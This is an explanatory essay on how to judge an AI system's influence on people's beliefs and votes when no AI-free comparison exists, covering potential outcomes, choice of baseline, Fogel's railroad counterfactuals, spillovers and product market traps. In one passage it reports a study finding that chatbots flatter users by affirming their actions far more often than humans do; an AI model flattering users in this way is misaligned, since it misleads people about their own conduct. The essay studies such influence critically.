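# Judging an AI's influence on people when there is no AI-free world to compare with

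## How influence is measured against what would have happened otherwise

An AI system influences a person when the person believes, wants or does something different from what they would have without it. A counterfactual is what would have happened if some stated thing, in this case the presence of the AI system, had been different. Much work in AI safety, law and social science depends on comparing what happened with a counterfactual. These comparisons have become harder to make as chatbots, AI agents and recommendation feeds (the ranked streams of posts and videos on social media) have spread.

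Suppose a voter, Dana, is deciding on a ballot measure that would let her town borrow money to rebuild a school. She leans towards yes. The evening before the election, she asks a chatbot how the loan would affect her property tax, asks two more questions, and votes no the next day.

The chatbot may have changed her mind, but that depends on what she would have done without it. She might have typed the same question into a search engine. She might have phoned her brother, who dislikes taxes and would have talked her into voting no. Or she might have looked nothing up and voted yes. The chatbot changed her vote compared with doing no research, but not compared with phoning her brother. As *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts it, anyone who says that an AI system influenced a human has to answer the question "relative to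 what?" The alternative used for the comparison is called the baseline.

### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Let Y be Dana's support for the loan on election day, on a scale from 0 to 100. Y(1) is her support if she uses the system, and Y(0) is her support if she does not. Statisticians call these her two potential outcomes and define the system's effect on her as the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

Dana used the chatbot, so we can observe her outcome with it, Y(1), but never her outcome without it, Y(0). Asking her to guess Y(0) does not help much, because she has already read the chatbot's answers. Having her repeat the evening without the chatbot fails for the same reason. For every person and every system, at most one of the two outcomes ever happens.

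Comparing chatbot users with people who did not use the chatbot is the obvious substitute for observing what would have happened otherwise, but it can mislead. Suppose a town has six voters, each of whom would use a search engine if they did not have the chatbot.

| Voter | Y(1), with the chatbot | Y(0), without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 40 | 55 | −15 |
| Eli | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| Farah | 30 | 50 | −20 |
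| Goran | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Hana | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Ivo | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | −10 |

A real researcher could not fill in this table, because half of its cells describe things that never happened. Suppose Dana, Farah and Hana turn to the chatbot because they already have doubts about the loan, and the other three don't use it. The researcher then sees average support of 30 among the users and 70 among the non-users, a gap of −40, which is four times the true average effect. The chatbot caused half of that gap by lowering support among its three users by 20 points on average. The other half would have existed anyway, because without the chatbot those three would have averaged 50 and the others 70. A larger sample of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

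Random assignment removes it. If a lottery decides who uses the chatbot, then doubts about the loan have nothing to do with who ends up in which group. Over many lotteries the two groups have the same average Y(0) and the same average Y(1), so that, writing E for an average,

E[Y among those assigned the chatbot] − E[Y among those assigned none] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

With only six people, a single lottery can still mislead. Of the 20 ways to pick three users, the draw that picks Dana, Farah and Hana gives −40, and the draw that picks the other three gives +20. But the mean over all 20 draws is exactly −10, and with thousands of voters nearly every draw lands close to the true average.

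The lottery reveals the average effect, but not the effect on Dana herself. An average of −10 is compatible with an effect of +10 on Eli and zero on Goran. The average could even be zero if a chatbot pushed half the town up and the other half down by the same amount. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a system manipulated a particular person.

The notation also depends on two assumptions. The first is that "without the chatbot" is a single condition. In practice, Y(0) is the outcome under whatever the control group (the participants who do not get the treatment) did that evening. If those voters searched the web, Y(0) includes the effect of any AI built into the search engine. The second assumption is that Dana's outcome depends only on her own assignment. If her brother uses a chatbot and tells her what he read, her Y(0) has no fixed value until someone specifies what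 he was doing.

### Practices that need a value for Y(0)

Four practices in AI safety and governance depend on this quantity, mostly without using the notation. Definitions of manipulation, in research and in law, turn on whether a system moved people away from the beliefs, preferences or decisions they would otherwise have had. Impact regularizers are penalties that designers add to an AI's objective to discourage side effects. They penalize the system for the difference between the world it brings about and a baseline world, often one in which it did nothing. Under consent standards, a user's agreement is meaningful only if the user could have refused and managed tolerably without the system. Audits of recommendation feeds compare what people see or come to think under a platform's ranking with what they would have seen or thought under another, such as chronological order.

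### Ambiguous, out of reach, or the wrong standard

Y(0) can let these practices down in three ways, and it pays to keep them apart because the remedies differ.

"Without AI" may have no single meaning. It could mean that Dana does not open this chatbot tonight, that she has no access to any chatbot, that nobody in her town has access, or that nobody ever built one. Even the narrowest reading leaves open what she does instead. In the table, she searches the web, and the chatbot's effect on her is −15. Suppose she would have ended at 65 after doing no research and at 35 after calling her brother. The same chatbot conversation then has an effect of −25 compared with no research and +5 compared with the call. Ben Tappin makes the same point about published experiments in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, where he shows that the choice of comparison can decide both the sign and the size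 of an effect. Stating the baseline resolves this ambiguity, which more data cannot do, although people may still disagree about which baseline matters.

What would have happened without AI can be clearly defined and still be impossible to estimate. One example is how a town would have voted if none of its residents had used a chatbot this year. To find out by random assignment, a researcher would need many similar towns and the power to keep chatbots out of half of them for a year. Randomly assigning residents within one town would not settle the question, because the people without chatbots would still talk to neighbours who use them. Comparing users with residents who avoid chatbots by choice doesn't work either, because whatever made those residents abstain may also affect how they vote. The problem in these cases is a lack of evidence, which a better study design can sometimes reduce.

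Y(0) may also be known exactly and still be the wrong standard to judge by. Suppose instead that Dana, left to herself, would have believed a false rumour that the loan would triple her tax, and would have voted no. The chatbot gives her the correct figure and she votes yes. The effect is large, but it is hard to see whom the chatbot wronged. Now suppose that the chatbot invents a frightening figure, but Dana was going to vote no anyway because she thinks the school is in the wrong place, and the figure does not even shift her support. The effect is zero, but the chatbot has still deceived her. A better experiment would not help in either case, because Y(0) is already known. We would still need a reason to treat the outcome without the system as the right one.

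People often use one phrase to make different objections. Someone who says "we can't know what she would have done" may mean that nobody has said which alternative to compare with, or that everyone agrees on the alternative but the data do not exist. Asking for more research makes sense in the second case but doesn't help in the first.

### How many people use AI, and how many meet it anyway

Ambiguity and missing evidence both get worse as AI spreads, so it matters how far AI has spread. As of late 2026, the answer depends heavily on whether one counts the people who use AI tools or the people their output reaches.

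A very large number of people use AI directly. OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and over 100 million of them pay for it, according to a Bloomberg story that the Chinese technology site DoNews relayed in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The company's figure in February was 900 million. Still, 1.2 billion is only about one in seven of the world's people.

Microsoft publishes a quarterly estimate of the share of working-age people (15 to 64) who use generative AI. That share rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). It was 18.8% in the second quarter, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *微软报告* (2026), so a little over four in five working-age people did not use these tools. The share varies widely, from 64.3% in Singapore to 33.0% in the United States,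 28.8% across the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North, and 16.2% across the Global South. The estimate covers only selected AI websites and apps and leaves out AI features inside other software, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February, found that about half use AI chatbots. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) gives the exact split as 49% who use them, up from 33% two years earlier, and 51% who do not, and reports that most of the non-users were 50 or older. Pew's figure is well above Microsoft's 33.0%, probably in part because Pew asked adults of all ages whether they use chatbots, while Microsoft estimates how many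 working-age people used particular products in one quarter. Non-users are plentiful, but treating them as a ready-made control group is risky because they differ from users at least in age, which also bears on how people vote, shop and get their news.

The share of people who use chatbots for a particular purpose can be far smaller than the share who use them at all. Dana is unusual. In a mid-October survey of 5,273 American adults, only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). A researcher could easily have found people who had not consulted a chatbot about the midterms.

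Many people are exposed to AI through search engines, which now place AI-written summaries above or beside their ordinary results. 77% of American adults say they see these summaries at least sometimes. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that the share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59% in August 2026. Only 4% said they never see them, and another 4% don't use search engines. These figures reflect what people notice, and Eddy acknowledges that some of the rise may come from people getting better at spotting the summaries. Seeing a summary also doesn't mean taking it in, but 60% of American adults read them, according to the Pew figure in Southern (2026), *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*.

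Pew Research Center's February survey is another sign of the gap between using AI and being exposed to it. In the survey, 36% of adults said they interact with AI at least several times a day, and another 30% said they do so between several times a week and about once a day. That adds up to 66%, while 49% of adults use chatbots, so at least 17% of adults interact with AI several times a week or more, by their own account, without using a chatbot.

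Other channels are harder to count. A feed determines which posts about the school loan Dana sees. A colleague repeats something he got from a chatbot. A volunteer may have drafted the leaflet on her doormat with an AI assistant. Surveys measure this influence poorly because people usually cannot tell when AI was involved. Someone who has never opened a chatbot can truthfully report no AI use even while AI shapes much of what they read.

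AI summaries in American search results can therefore fairly be called pervasive, but chatbot use worldwide cannot, because the large majority of people still do not use chatbots. These non-users are easy to find, but a comparison with people "without AI" seems to require people whom no AI output reaches, and they may be much scarcer, at least in the United States. If a researcher took away Dana's chatbot for the evening, she would still have the search summary, the feed, the colleague and the leaflet.

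## What a world without AI could mean

Suppose the researcher also takes away the search summary, the feed, the colleague's chatbot and the leaflet. Something has to replace each of them, and it isn't obvious what. The problem comes up even with a single system. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask what the absence of a recommender system (the software behind a feed) could reasonably mean. A footnote lists some candidates: the feed could show posts at random or newest first, the user could be on a competitor's platform with the competitor's recommender, or she could use no platform at all.

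People who worry about AI's effect on society often compare the present with a whole world without AI. Some think back to the year before a product launched, while others imagine that nobody ever invented the technology.

The same list works for Dana's chatbot, except for the random feed, because a chatbot that picked its words at random would be useless. The closest match is probably a plain version of the same model, without memory of past chats or the company's added instructions.

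Even the modest candidates need more detail than they seem to. A random feed could draw on the 200 accounts Dana follows, or on everything that anyone posted that day, much of it in languages she can't read. Once somebody chooses the pool, an engineer could build the feed. The year before launch is harder to use because other things have changed since then too. ChatGPT did not exist in the autumn of 2021, but interest rates were also different, and Dana's school may have been in better repair. Comparing her views then and now would attribute the effects of everything that happened in between to the chatbot. Avoiding that means keeping 2026 as it is and removing only the chatbots, which again raises the question of what removing them means.

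### Picking the nearest world

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed a standard account of what makes a sentence such as "If Dana had not used the chatbot, she would have voted yes" true. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. Among the worlds where Dana does not use the chatbot, the nearest are those most like the actual world. The sentence is true if she votes yes in all of these nearest worlds, according to the summary in *Special-science counterfactuals*.

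The same paper explains why "nearest" can be unclear. If the laws of nature and the past together fix everything that happens, then Dana could not have skipped the chatbot unless the past had been different or a law had failed. Lewis preferred the failed law. In his nearest worlds, history matches ours until shortly before the event in question, a local "small miracle" lets that event go differently, and the usual laws apply from there. In Dana's case, everything is the same until eight o'clock, when the app fails to load, and the evening continues from there without the chatbot.

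There may still be a tie, with a world in which Dana searches the web and votes yes exactly as close to the actual world as one in which she calls her brother and votes no. On Lewis's version, "she would have voted yes" and "she would have voted no" are then both false. On Stalnaker's, neither sentence is true or false. Either way, nobody can correctly assert that the loan lost her vote because of the chatbot.

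A larger supposition, such as "if nobody had ever built chatbots", makes it hard even to say where history branches. One could keep everything the same until November 2022 and stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT. But other companies had similar models, so they would also have to fail or hold back, one after another, for four years. One could instead branch in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots. That might require fewer unlikely events, but it would make nine years of history uncertain, including much of the progress in machine translation and web search. An even earlier branch may also remove the modern feed.

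Lewis ranked avoiding large, widespread miracles first, then a long match with actual history, then avoiding small miracles. He didn't say exactly when a series of small miracles adds up to a large one, and the choice between 2017 and 2022 depends on that.

Some conclusions hold no matter when the AI-free history is assumed to branch off from ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that the Americas would be very different if colonial powers had not invaded, which is easy to accept without knowing the details. It is just as safe to say that without chatbots fewer people would ask a computer for tax advice. How Dana's town would have voted is harder to say, because the result of a close ballot depends on details that differ between the possible AI-free worlds. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, separates "plausible world" counterfactuals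 from "miracle" ones and gives them different uses. Dana's evening without the app is a plausible-world counterfactual, while 2026 without machine learning is a miracle one.

### Many ways to have no AI

Epidemiologists ran into a practical version of this problem. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that whether obesity shortens life has no definite answer until someone specifies how people would lose the weight. Diet, exercise, surgery and smoking can all bring a person to the same body mass index, but they affect the risk of death differently. In their sense, an intervention is well defined when its description is specific enough that the remaining differences in how people carry it out don't matter to the outcome.

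"No AI" is too vague to define a comparison, because people can lose access to chatbots in different ways. A school can block them on its network, a government can ban them, a company can raise its prices, or the servers can go down. A ban may persuade people that chatbots are dangerous, while an outage interrupts them halfway through a task. People also differ in what they do instead.

Suppose that a hundred voters all respond as Dana does, with support of 40 after the chatbot, 55 after a search, 65 after no research and 35 after a call to a relative. One evening the chatbot goes down, and 50 of them search, 30 do nothing and 20 make the call. Average support without the chatbot is

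0.5 × 55 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.2 × 35 = 54,

so the chatbot's average effect is 40 − 54 = −14. In a town with closer families, where 20 search, 10 do nothing and 70 make the call, the average without it is 42 and the effect is only −2. Neither number is a mistake. Each is an average over several different treatments, weighted by how often each one happened, and it will mislead anyone who applies it to a town with a different mix.

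### America without railroads

Economic historians have argued for sixty years about how to estimate what the past would have been like without one pervasive technology. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without its railroads. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) recounts that he disagreed with the many historians who thought the answer was obvious because railroads were everywhere. How widely people use a technology does not show how much difference it makes. If railroads had been slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise just as good, everybody would have switched to them, but the country would have gained very little.

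Fogel measured the difference by the "social saving", the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railroads:

social saving = (cost per unit without railroads − cost per unit by rail) × quantity that went by rail.

The estimated saving from railways depends almost entirely on the alternative they are compared with. For farm goods travelling between regions, the saving was more than a third of national income compared with wagons, but about 1% compared with canals.

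The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux* notes that Fogel rejected the assumption that the economy had no alternative to railroads and could not have produced one. He used detailed maps of the terrain to plan 37 additional canals, 5,000 miles in all, that he thought would have covered their costs. He also allowed for better roads and assumed that farmers would have given up land too far from water. Adjustments of this kind lowered his estimate of what railroads saved on farm freight within regions to as little as 0.8% of gross national product. His upper limit for all freight, without these adjustments, was 4.7% according to Leunig and 6% to 7% according to the memorial article *In Memorium Robert W Fogel*. Fogel concluded that railroads had not been indispensable.

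Fogel's critics challenged his assumptions about canals and fixed shipments. Peter McClelland pointed out that canals carrying so much more freight might have become congested and expensive, or that engineers might have built larger, cheaper ones. Similarly, search engines in a 2026 without chatbots would not be those of 2022, because companies would have had four more years to work on them. Boyd and Walton objected that people would have shipped and travelled less at the higher price. Fogel accepted this and noted that allowing for it could cut his farm estimate by 28%. Paul David thought the method missed a large benefit, since cheap transport could let other industries grow and lower their own costs.

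A newer estimate shows how much one background assumption can matter. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) estimate that removing the railroads would have lowered American productivity in 1890 by 5.5% if the population had stayed the same. But many Americans in 1890 were recent immigrants, who might not have come to a poorer country. If the population instead shrinks until the remaining workers are as well off as they really were, the estimated loss is 27%. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimate that Fogel's extra canals would have offset only a small share of the loss.

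Without railroads, people might also have invented other things. Fogel argued that engines would have come sooner, according to a National Review article on his work. The social theorist Jon Elster attacked this kind of speculation in *Logic and Society* (1978). As Fearon explains the argument in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991), we could say when an America without railroads would have invented the internal combustion engine only if we had a strong theory of technical change. But a theory that strong would surely also show that railroads had to appear when they did, so we could not suppose a world without them. Elster's "scissors problem" is that we can legitimately assert fewer counterfactuals as our theories improve.

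Elster's objection seems too strong. Fearon points out that a cause may have been bound to happen and still be a cause. He replaces Elster's test with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's test of cotenability, which requires that the facts we use to trace the consequences could still have held if the supposition had been true. Under this test, a critic can't object merely that railroads were inevitable, but has to name something else that would have changed without them and altered the result. Engerman (1980), in *Counterfactuals and the new economic history*, also replied to Elster that the real disputes were more about facts and magnitudes than about logic.

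Under Fearon's test, Fogel's question is still legitimate, but a question about a world without AI is harder to defend. Fearon expects small causes, such as one policy decision, to pass more easily than big ones, such as nationalism. To work out how Dana's town would have voted if nobody had invented machine learning, one would want to hold fixed who lives there, which local newspapers survive and what the residents already think of the school board. Years of ranked feeds and automated advertising may have affected all three. Bernard Williams, reviewing Elster's book in the London Review of Books, found this style of history "bafflingly indeterminate" but closely tied to causal claims that most people want to make.

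A further difficulty with removing one inventor or company is that somebody else might have done the same thing. Elster took this up in *If Marx or Freud had never lived?* (2011). He looks for actual people who were doing similar work at the time, because he thinks it is not enough to say that an idea was "in the air". Such people are easy to find in OpenAI's case. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, so another company would probably have released a chatbot if OpenAI had not existed.

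### No neutral arrangement

A random or newest-first feed may not offer a neutral comparison either, even if nobody designed it to influence people. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave the classic argument for this in *Nudge* (2008). They imagine a school cafeteria manager who learns that children take more of whatever food comes first. She could try to stay out of it by arranging the food as the children would choose "on their own", but what they choose depends on the arrangement, so there is no such choice for her to copy. Putting the dishes in random order would still affect what the children eat.

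The effect can be large outside cafeterias too. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation, where the default on a form strongly affects how many people register because changing it takes effort. They also note that critics have long suspected nudging of being manipulative. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) argued that even if some influence is unavoidable, deliberately steering people through weaknesses in their reasoning threatens their control over their choices in a way that an accidental arrangement does not. Many nudges are easy to avoid. Sending Dana a reminder when she is most likely to give in is optional, whereas a cafeteria has to put the food somewhere.

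Thaler and Sunstein's argument implies that no feed ranking is free of influence. A newest-first feed can still serve as a reference policy, meaning a specified working system used as the baseline. Comparing the platform's ranking with it shows how the two differ, but not that either is free of influence.

### Whatever people would otherwise be doing

In his August 2026 essay, Tappin avoids most of these problems by asking a smaller question. He thinks the correct counterfactual depends on the goal of the comparison. For someone who wants to know how chatbot use affects individuals and society, he argues, it is "whatever people would have been doing otherwise". Medical researchers reason similarly when they test a new drug against the existing treatment, because that is what patients would normally have received.

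Tappin's main example is a study in *Science* that called flattery by chatbots harmful. It found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were largely anonymous Reddit users and advice columnists. In the study's experiments, people discussed a real quarrel with either a flattering chatbot or an unflattering one, and in one case the researchers had instructed the unflattering chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable. Tappin accepts that this measures the effect of more flattery against less. But without a chatbot, most people would discuss a quarrel with a spouse or a friend, who might take their side even more readily.

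In an experiment on loneliness, people spent 15 minutes talking to the language model GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 and talking to a stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not reduce it. So the chatbot helps someone who would otherwise have watched YouTube, but has no added benefit for someone who would otherwise have talked to a stranger. The experiment did not include time with friends or family, which might have reduced loneliness more than any of the four activities.

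Tappin's proposal has an advantage over the nearest-world approach because it replaces a puzzle about similarity with a question about substitution, or what people use or do instead when they lose a system. In the example of the hundred voters, this means finding out how many would search, do nothing or call a relative. Researchers can study that with time-use diaries, or by asking people to stop using a product for a while. Tappin warns that the evidence will be imperfect, because digital records miss what people do offline and people's own reports are unreliable.

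He also concedes that widespread adoption of AI can change the "menu" of alternatives, since the friend someone would have called may be busy with a chatbot. Suppose the 20 voters who would have called a relative find that relative busy in this way, and do nothing instead. Average support without the chatbot then rises from 54 to 60, and the chatbot's effect grows from −14 to −20, although the chatbot has not changed.

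If chatbots have made friends harder to reach, a lonely person's alternative to a chatbot tonight may be an evening alone. The chatbot then looks good by comparison, even though chatbots would have helped cause the lack of company. Tappin's baseline correctly describes what this person would do without a chatbot tonight, given how everyone else now lives. But it can't also be used to measure what chatbots have done to social life, because it already includes part of that effect.

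### Which absences are well defined

A version of "without AI" is well defined if someone could, at least in principle, carry it out from a stated moment, and if its description specifies everything else that would materially affect the outcome. Some versions meet these conditions much better than others.

| Version of "without AI" | Well defined? | What the description has to include |
|---|---|---|
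| A random or newest-first feed | Yes | The pool of posts it draws on |
| A competitor's product | Yes | Which product, as it worked on which date |
| One person without the system or platform | Yes, though the result may be a range of outcomes | How she loses it, for how long, and what she and others can still use |
| A whole town without it from now on | Yes, if the removal is specific enough | Who enforces it, for how long, and which other AI systems remain |
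| The year before launch | Only as a record of the past | Which later changes to keep, after which it becomes a different comparison |
| The technology never invented | Not for most questions about what particular people believe or choose | Where history branches and everything important that changes with it |

For the last of these, a researcher can assume the missing facts and calculate the result, as Hornbeck and Rotemberg did with population. If every reasonable set of assumptions gives an effect in the same direction, that direction is a real finding, even when the size of the effect is not. A close vote on a school loan is unlikely to be so robust, because the answer to "How would Dana's town have voted if nobody had invented AI?" depends on which reasonable assumptions the researcher chooses.

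## Why removing one user or one system does not show the effect of AI as a whole

Taking AI away from one person can give a very different estimate of how much AI influences people than taking it away from a whole town, even though both changes can be described precisely. An invented example with simple numbers shows why.

Noor lives in a large town where everyone uses an AI assistant. Her opinion of the mayor, on a scale from 0 to 100, shifts by 2 points because of her own AI use. It also shifts by 6 points times the share of other residents who use AI, because of what they tell her and what they post. Write a = 1 if Noor uses AI and a = 0 if she doesn't, and s for the share of the others who do. Then

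shift in Noor's opinion = 2a + 6s.

With everyone using AI, the shift is 8 points. If Noor alone quits, she still gets the 6 points from other people, so the difference is 2. If nobody in town had used AI, there would have been no shift, so the difference is 8.

Now suppose Noor's employer blocks only one assistant. She has a 0.9 probability of switching to another that affects her in the same way, and a 0.1 probability of going without one. The expected difference is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

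All three numbers are correct, but they apply to different policy questions. An employer who wonders whether blocking the assistant will change Noor's views needs the 0.2. Noor needs the 2 if she is deciding whether to give up AI to protect her own judgement. A council that wants to know how far AI has moved opinion in the town needs the 8.

A regulator deciding whether to withdraw one assistant from the whole town needs another number. If everyone uses that assistant and nine in ten would switch to an equivalent, withdrawing it would reduce Noor's expected shift by 0.8, from 8 to 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.2.

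The 2 is smaller than the 8 because of spillovers, the effects of one person's AI use on other people, and the 0.2 is smaller than the 2 because of substitution. A company could truthfully report that blocking its assistant barely changes a user's opinions, but that would not be evidence that AI barely changes opinion in the town.

### What an experiment on individuals can recover

Statisticians call such spillovers interference, and the notation Y(1) and Y(0) assumes there are none. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) traces this assumption to David Cox in 1958 and notes that researchers often leave it unstated.

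To drop the assumption, let z be a list of who uses AI in a town of n people, with a 1 for each user and a 0 for each non-user. Person i's outcome is then Yᵢ(z), which may depend on the whole list. The average effect of everyone using AI, compared with no one using it, is

(1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(everyone uses AI) − Yᵢ(no one uses AI)].

The average effect of one person's use, while everyone else carries on, is

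(1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(everyone uses AI) − Yᵢ(everyone except i uses AI)].

If all the residents are like Noor, these are 8 and 2. Without interference they would be equal.

*Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (2021) points out that the everyone-versus-no-one effect is well defined whatever form the interference takes, but that data generally cannot identify it without further assumptions. Suppose researchers recruit 200 residents of Noor's town and pay a random half of them to quit AI. Opinion of the mayor would average 50 if no one in town used AI. The people who keep AI average 58, and the people who quit average 56 because other residents' AI use still affects them. In a second town, opinion without AI would average 56, and AI use adds 2 points with no spillovers, so the experiment finds the same averages of 58 and 56. Surveys taken before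 the experiments would also match, yet the effect of everyone using AI is 8 points in Noor's town and 2 in the other. Recruiting 2,000 residents would measure the 2-point gap more precisely but would not help researchers tell the towns apart.

Basse and Airoldi (2017), in *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing*, prove that if one person's AI use can affect other people in any way, then what people do when half of them use AI gives no information about what they would do if all or none of them did. If a lottery always gives AI to some people and not to others, no formula for estimating the effect of everyone using AI rather than no one is right on average for every possible pattern of outcomes. However many people take part, any formula will have a mean squared error of at least M²/8 for some pattern of outcomes, where outcomes lie between 0 and M. On a 100-point scale,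 that is a typical error of at least about 35 points.

It helps less than one might expect to assume that Noor's opinion depends only on her own AI use and that of her contacts. The natural estimate then relies on people whose contacts all have the same assignment as they do. If a coin toss decides each assignment and Noor has 100 contacts, the chance that all of them match her is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Basse and Airoldi show that on a random network the estimate becomes reliable in large samples if people have fewer than one contact each on average, but not if the average is at least the square root of the population, which is 100 contacts in a town of 10,000.

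Sävje and colleagues reach a more optimistic result about a different quantity. When interference is limited, ordinary trials still give good estimates of the average effect of changing one person's treatment while everyone else's stays as the lottery assigned it. So interference need not invalidate older experiments that ignored it. In Noor's town, though, such an experiment would estimate the 2, not the 8.

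The usual way to get closer to the full effect of 8 is to randomize whole groups, such as towns. If people influenced only others in their own town, the gap between towns with and without AI would be 8. But if half of the people who influence Noor live elsewhere and keep using AI, she still shifts by 3 in a town without AI, and the gap is only 5.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues for trials on whole groups in the debate over teenagers' mental health, and suggests that they could also help in studying widespread access to generative AI. Critics of the idea that social media has seriously harmed teenagers often cite trials in which quitting has only small benefits. Felton replies that these trials mostly remove one person from social media while her friends stay on it. Her friends may still show her posts, pass their anxiety on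 to her, and have less time for her offline. News outlets may also have adapted to what people share, which even a trial on whole schools would miss.

Felton cites a trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani that randomized groups and found suggestive evidence of larger effects per person when people deactivate together. But only about a third of the people asked to deactivate alongside the main participants did so.

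Felton also points out that quitting social media is different from never having started. Most trials compare people who have used social media for years with similar people who stop for one to three weeks, but the public debate is about growing up with or without it. The same could be true of AI. If Noor's 2 points come from habits of thought she formed over two years, a three-week break might show no effect.

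### Apps that people want to keep but wish were gone

A technology's individual and collective effects can have opposite signs. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) found this for TikTok and, less clearly, for Instagram. In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, to put a price on four weeks without the app. Each student considered three arrangements. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that a computer would draw a random payment and that a deal would go ahead only if the payment met the student's price.

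| Arrangement for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The student deactivates alone | Ask for $55 | Ask for $47 |
| The student deactivates after the other participants at her university have had a paid offer to do the same | Ask for $39 | Ask for $37 |
| All participants at her university deactivate, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

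The $55 comes from comparing using TikTok with being off it while everyone else is on. The $24 comes from comparing using it with a campus where no participant has it. Together, the averages imply that being off TikTok alone is $79 worse for a student than being off it with everyone else. An economist who took the $55 as the benefit of TikTok's existence would be including the value of not being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

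The students who did not use the apps give more direct evidence of spillovers. On average, they would pay $65 to have the other participants leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram, though only 25 students did not use Instagram. Among users who wished the apps did not exist, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*).

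The case for a trap is stronger for TikTok, where 60% of users would pay for everyone to leave. Only 46% of Instagram users would, and the median Instagram user wanted to be paid $10 instead. The sample is also selective. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably value the apps more. No mass deactivation took place, because the researchers had made it conditional on recruiting two thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at 45% on average, so they did not treat it as purely hypothetical. As a check, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, and students still wanted money to give those up together.

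People's answers also depend on the scale of the removal they imagine. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay to have the app removed from their campus for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it.

Something similar may be happening with AI in schools. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 2,000 parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. When the share of other teenagers using AI rose from 20% to 80%, the average offer rose by more than 60%. Yet 44% of the parents who had read only about AI's short-term benefits said they would prefer a world where no students were allowed to use it. That share was 57% among parents who also read about an experiment in which students who had practised with AI later scored nearly 20% lower without it, but reading about the experiment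 had almost no effect on what parents would pay. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) reports that about a fifth of parents said they decided as they did because they feared their child would fall behind.

A parent can buy a child an AI subscription and still sincerely support banning AI for the whole class. When deciding whether to buy, the parent compares the child having AI with the child going without it while classmates use it. A ban would remove it for everyone in the class. Sales figures are therefore poor evidence that parents are glad the product exists, and neither the purchase nor the support for a ban shows how AI affects children's learning.

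### Substitutes depend on who else is leaving

Noor's 0.9 chance of switching to an equivalent assistant was an assumption. What people switch to can depend on how many others are losing the same product. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* in January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok. They asked 900 young American TikTok users how much they would need to be paid to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat. Each person answered for one of these apps in three situations: if they kept TikTok, if only they lost it, and if everyone in the country lost it.

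If losing TikTok makes someone value Snapchat more, Snapchat is a substitute for them. When people imagined being the only one to lose TikTok, about as many valued Snapchat less as valued it more. Under a national ban, those who valued it more outnumbered those who valued it less by 14.8 percentage points. For Instagram, the margin rose from 13.9 points to 48.1. A messaging app is a much more useful replacement when one's friends are looking for one too.

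These are stated values, not records of what people did. But in a separate challenge, more than 800 University of Chicago students limited TikTok and Instagram together for two weeks. They replaced 86% of the time they cut with time on other social apps, compared with 9% to 41% in some earlier studies of people who quit alone. The challenge had no randomized control group, so the difference may have other causes.

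Having friends who use the same product probably matters less for AI assistants than for Snapchat, because a person can get tax advice from an assistant that nobody else uses. Even so, a study that takes an assistant away from one worker may be a poor guide to what would happen if her whole company lost it and had to choose a replacement together.

### Five assistants with the same advice

If Noor's chance of finding an equivalent assistant rises from 0.9 to 1, removing hers makes no difference. Suppose five assistants would each advise her to vote against the mayor, and advice from any one of them is enough to persuade her. Removing one would not change her vote, but removing all five would lead her to vote for him. Each of the five companies can truthfully say that its product made no difference to her vote, although the products together decided it.

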